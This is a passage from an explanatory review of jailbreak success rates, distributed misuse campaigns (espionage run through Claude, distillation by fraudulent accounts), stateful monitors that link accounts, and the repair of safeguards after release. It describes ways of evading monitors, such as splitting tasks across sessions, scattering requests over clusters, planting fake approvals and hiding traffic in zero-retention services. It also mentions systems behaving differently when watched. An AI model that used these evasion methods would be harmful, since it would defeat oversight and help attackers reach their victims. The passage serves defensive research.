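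Outside testers, including Trajectory Labs, had little success with Fable 5.1. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could use in an attack. Gray Swan, which had helped run the earlier bounties, used an automated attacker trained on real techniques. The attacker tried 100 plainly harmful questions and 100 that also had legitimate uses. It got useful information on only two, both from the second group.

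Gray Swan's attacker also got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic did not count this as a failure because its policy had changed. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities and blocks this only for compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. By September, Anthropic therefore permitted much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.

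The change also reduced false positives. Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar change to the biology classifiers, which now block far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

Outside hacking and biology, the newer model may be easier to jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used one language model to attack others with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to child safety. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

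| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a wording that works by learning from each reply | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Both Fable models gave almost no help with writing exploits or ransomware, which fits Anthropic's own results. Fable 5.1 did worst on subjects that the special classifiers do not cover. On psychological manipulation, a single persuasive rewording succeeded 45.6 per cent of the time.

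Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so some of the difference may come from a better attacker. But in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. When Franco's attacks that adapted to replies succeeded, they usually did so within one or two rounds of rewording, with no human expert involved.

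## Attacks split across many accounts, and monitoring that links them

Anthropic has disclosed two large distributed attacks, in which no single conversation had to look harmful. One was an espionage campaign in 2025, and the other used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

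The group's software split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and only the group's software kept track of the whole attack. The operators also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At the attack's peak, the group sent several requests a second, faster than a person could type. The volume of requests seems to have exposed the group more than the content of any one request, so a slower attacker might have gone undetected for longer. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown, but it did not act in time to prevent the successful break-ins.

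Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began developing ways to investigate distributed attacks. Claude's errors had also hindered the attackers. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results.

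The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, worked in a similar way. Anyone can now download software that does much of the coordination.

### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

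In this case, the companies split the collection of a training set across many accounts. A request for a careful data analysis looks like ordinary office work, and the accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. The purpose became clear only when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt.

Anthropic linked the accounts through their internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Metadata from some requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at one of the companies, Moonshot. Anthropic detected the copying by another company, MiniMax, while it was still under way and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

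Anthropic built new detection tools, tightened its checks on some types of account and shared what it knew with other AI companies. But the counts it published in September were much higher.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
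| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | none | no count (it bought transcripts from data vendors) |

The periods differ, and some of the increase may come from better detection. In June, Anthropic had put Alibaba's total at 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train three versions of its Qwen model, so the bans came too late to prevent that training.

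Anthropic competes with these companies, and its February post also argued for the chip export controls it has long supported. But OpenAI also told a House committee about similar copying by DeepSeek, according to Just Security. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in September. It added that nobody had measured how much Chinese AI depends on the practice.

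### Why judging one conversation at a time fails

In a distributed attack, a safety classifier that reads one conversation is often correct to judge it harmless, since honest users send the same request for good reasons. A more accurate classifier helps only a little, because the evidence that would identify the attacker is in other conversations.

Suppose an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to send each piece of an attack. Seeing one piece multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5, which is far too little to justify blocking anyone. Ten linked pieces multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, if each is independent evidence. The actual increase would be smaller, because an honest user's requests are also related to each other.

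Red-teaming also misses these attacks if it grades each conversation separately. If a bug bounty hunter uses ten accounts to collect ten harmless answers that combine into a forbidden one, a grader would not count any single transcript as a failure.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting helps an attacker. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, into parts and gave the parts to nine models in three ways, with 20 runs for each combination. A run succeeded if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist for the project. On average, 18.7 per cent of runs succeeded when the model got all the parts in one message, 26 per cent when it got them one after another in a conversation, and 37.4 per cent when each part went to a new session.

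Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts went to separate sessions, which supports the explanation that the models no longer recognised the project. But splitting barely helped against two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two projects are also too few to show how often splitting would work in general.

### Remembering what one user has asked

A company can recover some of the missing evidence by keeping track of each user's earlier sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test of such defences in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They needed questions that a guarded model refuses, a weak model gets wrong, and a strong model could answer if it did not refuse. Only about 1 per cent of their 4,800 candidates met all three conditions, which left 50 biology questions. They also made a set of questions about hacking.

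The attacker was a weak model that split each question into innocent-looking ones, asked the guarded model each one and worked out an answer from the replies. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3 per cent of the time. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7 per cent, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6 per cent. The questions were multiple-choice, so the attacker could have guessed some of the answers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was easier to jailbreak, splitting did no better than the best jailbreak.

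The researchers measured detection as the probability that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard safety classifier that judged one message at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

Judging users instead of individual messages helped. If a detector reads only a user's most recent messages, an attacker can ask harmless questions until the suspicious messages are no longer included. The researchers' detector instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, however old. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained classifier. An attacker who mixed in many harmless questions could still greatly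 increase the number of false positives.

The test was hard in one respect, because the harmless users were also asking pieces of biology questions. It would be much easier to tell an attacker from someone who wants a cooking recipe.

Isak and Dressman think keeping a record of suspicious messages is the wrong approach, because a login page or code for sending email becomes suspicious only alongside other components. In their detector, experts list the components each kind of attack needs, and the system records which ones a user has obtained. If an attack needs five components and the company sets the limit at four, the detector flags the user at the fourth, even if the first came months earlier, with harmless conversations in between.

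This should work well against a patient attacker, but only for attacks on the list. It could also flag a web developer who builds login pages and mailing lists for a living.

Both methods assume an attacker uses only one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that opening new accounts takes money and effort, and that switching between them can look suspicious. These obstacles may stop an amateur, but the copying campaigns used thousands of accounts at a time.

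### Linking accounts while an attack is under way

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for related requests from different accounts. To create an attack to test it on, they gave a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, a set of difficult hacking exercises. They had it pass small jobs, usually disguised as ordinary engineering, to copies of GPT-5.2 without giving any copy the overall aim.

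gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises on its own, but with help from GPT-5.2 it solved 37 to 40 per cent in the best set-ups. A monitor that read each session separately caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack, and the attack could complete essentially the whole break-in before the monitor detected it.

The researchers' stateful monitor handles each new request in four steps:

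1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. **Cluster.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of related requests. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
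4. **Review.** If the request is fairly suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples from the cluster together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Suppose the standard monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and three accounts send related requests that score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45. Each request would pass alone. If a cluster goes to review when its three highest scores total more than 1.2, this cluster would go to review because its scores total 1.35.

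Clustering also makes the system fast enough to use live. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 1,000 clusters, the system compares each new request with 1,000 cluster centres instead of with every conversation. About 99 per cent of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

### How much of the attack it caught

To evaluate the monitor, the researchers hid 50 distributed attacks among harmless records of coding agents and web chats. They ran the test with 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, then with 100, and repeated it five times with fresh harmless conversations. Both the stateful and the standard monitor used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge.

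A monitor caught a campaign if it refused at least one of the harmful requests, and produced a false positive if it refused anything in a harmless conversation.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | standard | 55% | 1.47% |
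| 100 | stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better in every comparison. At its more sensitive setting, it also caught attacks earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps on the researchers' measure of delay. The standard monitor took 37.2 steps and caught 68.3 per cent of campaigns. An attacker can still do a lot in 25 steps, and refusing a request does not undo the steps already completed.

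The researchers say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't clearly show this, since the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points with ten times as much harmless traffic and about 11 with a hundred times as much. But both monitors caught fewer campaigns at these settings when there was more harmless traffic, and attacks on a real service would probably be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

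### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user names. They could see how suspicious the monitor rated each request and which cluster it assigned the request to, and they could reset the monitor's memory to try again. A real attacker would have none of this information.

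The exercise exposed two faults:

- Attackers could scatter related requests over several neighbouring clusters by changing superficial details such as names and vocabulary. No single cluster then collected enough evidence for a prompt review. The researchers changed the system so that it considers a group of related clusters together.
- Ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory too long and made later harmless requests look suspicious, which produced many false positives. The researchers had the system remove duplicates and show the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples.

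The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to catch. People developing a jailbreak try many versions of it, and the versions resemble each other even when they come from different accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. It caught 82 per cent of the sessions in which red-teamers tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals.

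Sharing a jailbreak on the forums described earlier makes it dangerous, but also easier to detect, because a thousand people pasting the same jailbreak create a thousand similar conversations. Nobody has tested the monitor against that many people.

### What a 1.47 per cent false positive rate means

If a service has a million harmless conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent produces 14,700 wrong flags a day. Suppose another 100 conversations belong to attackers and the monitor flags 66 of them. The share of flags that are correct is

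66 ÷ (66 + 14,700) ≈ 0.45%

or about one in 224. The monitor could be excellent at telling harmful from harmless conversations and still be wrong nearly every time it raised an alarm, because harmless conversations are so much more common.

At five minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take about 1,230 hours, or a full working day for more than 150 people. A flagged conversation usually looks innocent by itself, so reviewers would also need to read the linked conversations from other accounts, which may well take more than five minutes.

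The monitor in the experiment avoids this labour by refusing requests automatically, but it wrongly refuses some honest users. Someone who has 200 conversations a year would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one wrong refusal if the errors were spread evenly. In practice, the errors would probably fall mostly on security professionals, whose work resembles an attack. The monitor's rate of wrong refusals is also about 30 times the refusal rate of the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++.

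A second automatic check could reduce the reviewers' work. If it cleared 99 per cent of the wrong flags and kept 90 per cent of the right ones, people would have about 206 cases to review, 59 of them real. This would take roughly 17 hours a day, which a small team could manage. But the 1.47 per cent rate already reflects a review by a language model, and another model might make many of the same mistakes.

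The company can also respond to a flag less severely. Anthropic now requires some suspicious customers to verify their identity, and bans them only if they fail. An honest customer who gets flagged spends a few minutes on verification and keeps the account. This makes a higher false positive rate tolerable, though it would not stop an attack that finishes within the hour.

### Slower searches through stored conversations

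Live monitoring requires a decision within moments, and its designers have to specify what kind of harm to look for. An alternative is to search stored conversations later for patterns nobody predicted. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this.

In Clio, a model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating its topic, and leaves out private details. Clio groups conversations with similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. It then arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start from "writing" and work down to a topic as narrow as formulaic articles for search engines. Analysts see the descriptions but not the conversations.

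In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent into the right category. Random guessing would have been right 5 per cent of the time. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, far less than paying people to read them.

Anthropic used Clio to find a coordinated network of automated accounts that were writing search-engine spam with the free version of Claude, and banned them. No single article would have looked harmful. Anthropic has also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after launching new features, and to find subjects on which its classifiers block too much or too little. Testers can use what this monitoring finds to decide what to include in the next round of testing.

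Tamkin and colleagues did not measure how many abusive networks Clio misses. Its privacy rules probably make it miss small ones, because it discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. The attacks that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built did best with about ten helpers, so such an attack could be missing from Clio's results altogether. Clio is much better suited to finding the copying campaigns, which involved millions of similar exchanges.

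Speed is the other weakness. Sorting all stored conversations again for every new request would be too slow and expensive, so a company does it periodically. This is soon enough to shut down a spam network, but a hacker may have stolen the data by then.

### What monitoring cannot link

Every method of linking accounts requires the company to keep conversations and compare them across customers, and many customers have good reasons to object. Anthropic stores traffic on its strongest models for only 30 days, and some business customers using other models have agreements that the provider will store nothing. Attackers have used these agreements to hide their activity.

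In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that let researchers use Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the researchers were doing work that could make viruses more dangerous. The platform sent their requests through a service with no data retention, which hid the content. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through services that stored nothing.

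A monitor that treats each account as one person makes errors when access is resold. Anthropic investigated one reseller's account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that combined their requests could easily flag an attack where none existed. Conversely, someone who buys access from five resellers looks like five people. Clustering requests by content avoids some of these errors, but it also groups honest strangers who do similar work.

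According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using a Moonshot model. Because the requests were genuine, a monitor designed to detect artificial prompts would have flagged few of them.

Attackers can also divide the work between providers, so that no company sees all of it. One Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people and chatted with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Other companies' models made the pictures and suggested replies for paid staff. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies. Such sharing works once someone has discovered a scheme, but companies probably could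 not routinely compare customers' conversations without a serious loss of privacy.

A provider cannot see what attackers do with models on their own computers. In the experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, a stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90 per cent of the hacking exercises both alone and when it passed disguised jobs to GPT-5.2. An attacker with a model that good has little reason to use a monitored service for tasks of this difficulty.

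All the detection rates for stateful monitoring come from simulated traffic. The harmless conversations came largely from collections of programming tasks and agent records, which may include little legitimate security work, and the researchers built the attacks themselves. Either could make detection look easier than it would be on a real service. Companies could run the same test by hiding simulated attacks in their own traffic, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published results from one. Their threat reports describe only the campaigns they caught, so outsiders can't calculate what share they miss.

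## Repairing safeguards after release

Even after a company finds an attack, users can keep sharing the method until the company repairs the safeguard. Suppose a forum's members use a new jailbreak 10 times on the first day, and the number of uses doubles each day. They will have used it 1,270 times after a week and 10,230 times after ten days, so delaying the repair by those three days allows about eight times as much misuse.

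### From a report to a confirmed fault

Monitoring that links accounts can reveal jailbreaks, but companies also learn of them in other ways. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, describes three: slower monitors that review conversations afterward, a bounty that pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. The slower monitors can be more accurate than live classifiers because no user is waiting for an answer, but they can cover only the conversations that privacy and retention rules allow Anthropic to keep.

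A bounty for jailbreaks has to compete with what other buyers would pay. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a top reward of $26,000, or $520 an hour if a skilled red-teamer needs 50 hours to find a jailbreak. The company planned to check whether jailbreaks were worth more on the black market and, if so, to consider raising the reward.

Next, someone has to confirm that the reported method works. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates this. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the accompanying request, attaches it to several other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it missed 4.1 per cent of the jailbreaks. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, since it raises too many false alarms to retrain a classifier by itself.

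Human confirmation also protects against poisoning. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a safety classifier that other businesses put in front of their chatbots. Since April 2026, it has repaired the classifier with a largely automatic system. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that staff still confirm every new threat before the system retrains. Without that step, a group could flood the service with strange but harmless messages and perhaps teach the classifier to block such messages for everyone.

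The company then has to decide how urgent the fault is. In 2025, Anthropic considered how widely known a jailbreak was, how many tasks it unlocked, how much of the model's ability it left intact, what a fix would cost and how the fix would affect honest users. It expected to fix many faults in one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but allowed weeks or months for those that needed a new design. Under the severity scale Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 dispute, reviewers can raise a jailbreak's rating if no fix is likely soon.

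### Turning one attack into a thousand examples

The usual repair is to retrain a safety classifier, which is much quicker and cheaper than retraining the model it guards. But the company may have seen only one example of the attack, and a classifier retrained on one example may recognise little beyond that example's exact wording.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested that a developer could watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each one along with its likely variations, instead of trying to build a defence that nobody could break. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

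The researchers' method, "jailbreak proliferation", uses a language model to summarise how the observed attack works and then write new attacks in the same style for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 new attacks for each kind of attack, added harmless messages and trained a classifier on the mixture. They set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests near their previous level, and these refusals rose only slightly.

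One test used six kinds of attack on GPT-4o and two small open models. After the classifier had seen one example of each kind, the success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for further attacks of the same kind and by 93.6 per cent for altered attacks, such as one that used a different code to disguise the request.

Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers trained the classifier only on the observed attacks, 12 per cent of repeated and altered attacks combined succeeded. With all the generated examples, about 1.3 per cent did. Simple rules that search for telltale text were also good at blocking repeated attacks, but much worse at blocking altered ones.

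These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance. Members of a forum would see which messages the repaired system refused and keep changing them until one got through. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks around it. The study also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, so it did not measure how long detection would take.

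### What later work confirmed and corrected

Anthropic repeated the experiment with attacks by real people. It took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its first Constitutional Classifiers and divided them by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The later attackers had never faced the repaired classifier, so the experiment shows that a repair can work against attacks people were already going to try, but it doesn't test the attacks they would devise in response.

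Safeguards also need continuing repair. Piet and colleagues collected jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023 and trained a detector on the first month of data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. In a stricter test, with a false positive rate of only 0.1 per cent, retraining the detector every week on labels it generated cut the share missed from 4 to 0.3 per cent and worked as well as retraining with human labels.

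Training a detector on its own labels works only while jailbreaks change gradually. If the detector labels an entirely new kind of attack as harmless, it then trains on that error. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, and they partly simulated how jailbreaks spread, using users' votes on a website that collected them.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) addressed the worry that a classifier might forget old attacks as it learned new ones. Its designers updated one classifier for each attack in turn, and it still blocked 98 per cent of attacks on average. But it starts learning only when a message looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation written in ordinary prose, it did not detect the messages as unusual and never adapted. Although they were comparing it with their own product, the weakness follows from AdaptiveGuard's design.

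Ming and colleagues provide the best evidence that rapid repair works outside an experiment. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats got past Sangfor's classifier, and an automatic repair system handled 14 of them. In the six cases studied closely, a repair took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. The system failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages. It tried twice before passing the attack to staff.

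The 16-hour repair time doesn't include the time it takes to discover the threat, and Sangfor's staff need at least 30 examples before they start. If discovery takes two weeks, cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 shortens the total delay by less than a fifth.

Some faults need a new design instead of new examples, as when Anthropic introduced the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers took an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the old design, and 100 hours to find one for the new design. A jailbreak counted if it produced answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

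### Checking what the repair broke

The easiest way to block an attack is to block everything that looks like it, so a company has to test each repair on harmless requests. Before its repair, Sangfor's classifier caught 97 per cent of harmful requests disguised as role-play, a common tactic, but also blocked 67 per cent of harmless role-play requests. The company generated equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in the same style and trained the classifier mainly on those it had misclassified or classified with low confidence. Afterwards, it caught 98 per cent of the harmful requests and blocked under 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

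Anthropic's 2025 repair raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. The company thought it could reverse this by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data. Fable 5's retrained classifier had a similar side effect on ordinary coding.

Removing false positives can take longer than blocking an attack. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice. The 7 August update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Research questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

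The last step is to attack the repaired system again, including with old methods. Sangfor scores each new version from 0 to 100, counting both the threats it misses and the harmless messages it blocks. The company releases a version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Sangfor trains each version from the same original model on every example it has kept, so staff can discard a bad update completely. These tests use known attacks, so they can show that a repair has not reopened an old fault, but people still have to look for ways around the repair.

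### An old jailbreak on a new model

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026 without fixing a jailbreak that someone had already posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried the jailbreak on the new model and reported in May, in *Security Stress Test*, that it worked without any changes.

The FAR.AI researchers asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request but complied every time they used the old jailbreak. Two other attacks, which took roughly 45 and 150 minutes of work, succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

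*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports a more favourable result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of three models that gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain ones. Across all the models tested, unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent for plain prompts to 18.65 per cent for jailbreak prompts. The benchmark and FAR.AI can both be right, because the benchmark combines results from many attacks, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that worked on this model. FAR.AI's result is the better guide to what a group that shares its discoveries could do, because such a group would use the attack that works every time.

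FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service. DeepSeek could have protected that service with a strong safety classifier, as Anthropic does with its models, and could still add one. It cannot do this for people who have downloaded the model's weights.

### Why released weights cannot be repaired

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a working copy. They can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see requests, ban accounts or install updates. They can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June, it could cut off every user in one evening because nobody outside the company had a copy.

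Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can still add classifiers and watch for abuse after release, and websites can stop offering a dangerous version to new users. Open weights also let outside researchers look for rare failures with methods that require access to a model's internals. These measures could reduce casual misuse, but a determined group needs only one copy of the model. The developer therefore has to find the serious faults before release, and red-teamers have to assume that attackers can retrain the model.

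### What NIST found about monitoring

Even companies that control their models have little agreed guidance on monitoring and repair. An American government review, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, documents the gaps. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. Its staff held three workshops in 2025, with more than 250 participants in all, and reviewed 87 papers. They distinguish six kinds of monitoring:

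| Kind | What it checks | A difficulty the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | whether the system still works as intended | staff often lack correct answers to compare its output with |
| Operational | whether the service runs reliably | records are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | how people interact with the system, and the quality of its output | usage records do not reveal what users intend |
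| Security | whether attackers can exploit or misuse it | a system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | whether it follows laws and rules | many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | its wider effects on people | a harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

A coordinated campaign can fall under several of these headings. Feedback poisoning, for instance, is an attack, but staff may first notice it as a decline in answer quality. If separate teams handle security and quality, each may have only part of the evidence.

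Several of the gaps Rao and colleagues found concern what happens after monitoring detects an anomaly. Participants said the plan for responding was unclear. They asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. They also wanted thresholds for how far a system's performance could fall before someone had to act.

"AI incident" has no clear definition, and each public database of incidents uses its own criteria, so nobody can simply compare or add up their counts. Participants thought incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage and companies had little incentive to disclose failures. One said open-weight models were "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

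The review suggests that many people responsible for monitoring had no common procedure for repairing a problem once they had detected it. It collects what practitioners said and what other papers had found, but does not measure how well any company monitors its systems or tell companies what to do. Its workshops took place well before the incidents of 2026.

### What the law requires in late 2026

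The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to test them, while the United States has no general federal law requiring this. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations.

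| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | since 1 January 2026 |
| Testing before release | developers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and a summary of the results for each new model |
| Monitoring afterwards | developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and keep track of serious incidents | developers must publish, and follow, a plan for identifying and responding to critical incidents |
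| Reporting | serious incidents "without undue delay" | critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The AI Act does not specify how long testing must last. Its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first incident report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Separate rules on monitoring and incident reporting cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, but the EU has postponed most of them from August 2026 to December 2027.

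New York has passed the RAISE Act, which is similar to California's law and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal testing before release still depends largely on companies' cooperation. In June, Anthropic listed early access for government testers among its commitments and called for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. The federal government used export controls when it wanted to stop Fable 5.

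The reporting duties in both laws mostly begin once a model has caused serious harm. If a company discovers a universal jailbreak before anyone has used it, that would generally not count as a serious incident in the EU or a critical incident in California. So the laws do little to make companies share near misses that others could learn from. The EU's duties also apply to open models with systemic risk, but their developers can track only the incidents that others report to them.

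### Whether repair excuses early release

A company that can repair a safeguard within a day has less reason to delay a launch. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that developers kept a "move fast and break things" attitude even in fields where mistakes have grave consequences. A quicker repair would not have justified launching Grok's image editing, because one plain test request would have exposed the fault.

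Some attacks appear only when a system is in use, so delaying release would not reveal them. Users of 4chan looked for new wordings in response to Microsoft's filters, which they could not have done before the filters existed. Meta's classifier improved greatly after it was trained on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Even a company that waited until its testers found no new problems would need a way to repair the system after launch.

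Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on how much harm a failure does before the repair. Peng and colleagues, who propose rapid response, write that it suits failures that each do little damage but may be inadequate where a single answer can cause substantial harm.

| Harm | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot learns a bad habit | restore an earlier version | decisions that users made on its advice |
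| A network of accounts posts spam | ban the accounts | little, once websites delete the posts |
| Users make sexual images of a real person | block the requests and delete the images from its own site | copies elsewhere, and the victim's distress |
| A hacker breaks into an organisation | ban the accounts and warn the victim | the hacker's copy of the data |
| Someone obtains instructions for a weapon | block the method | the instructions |
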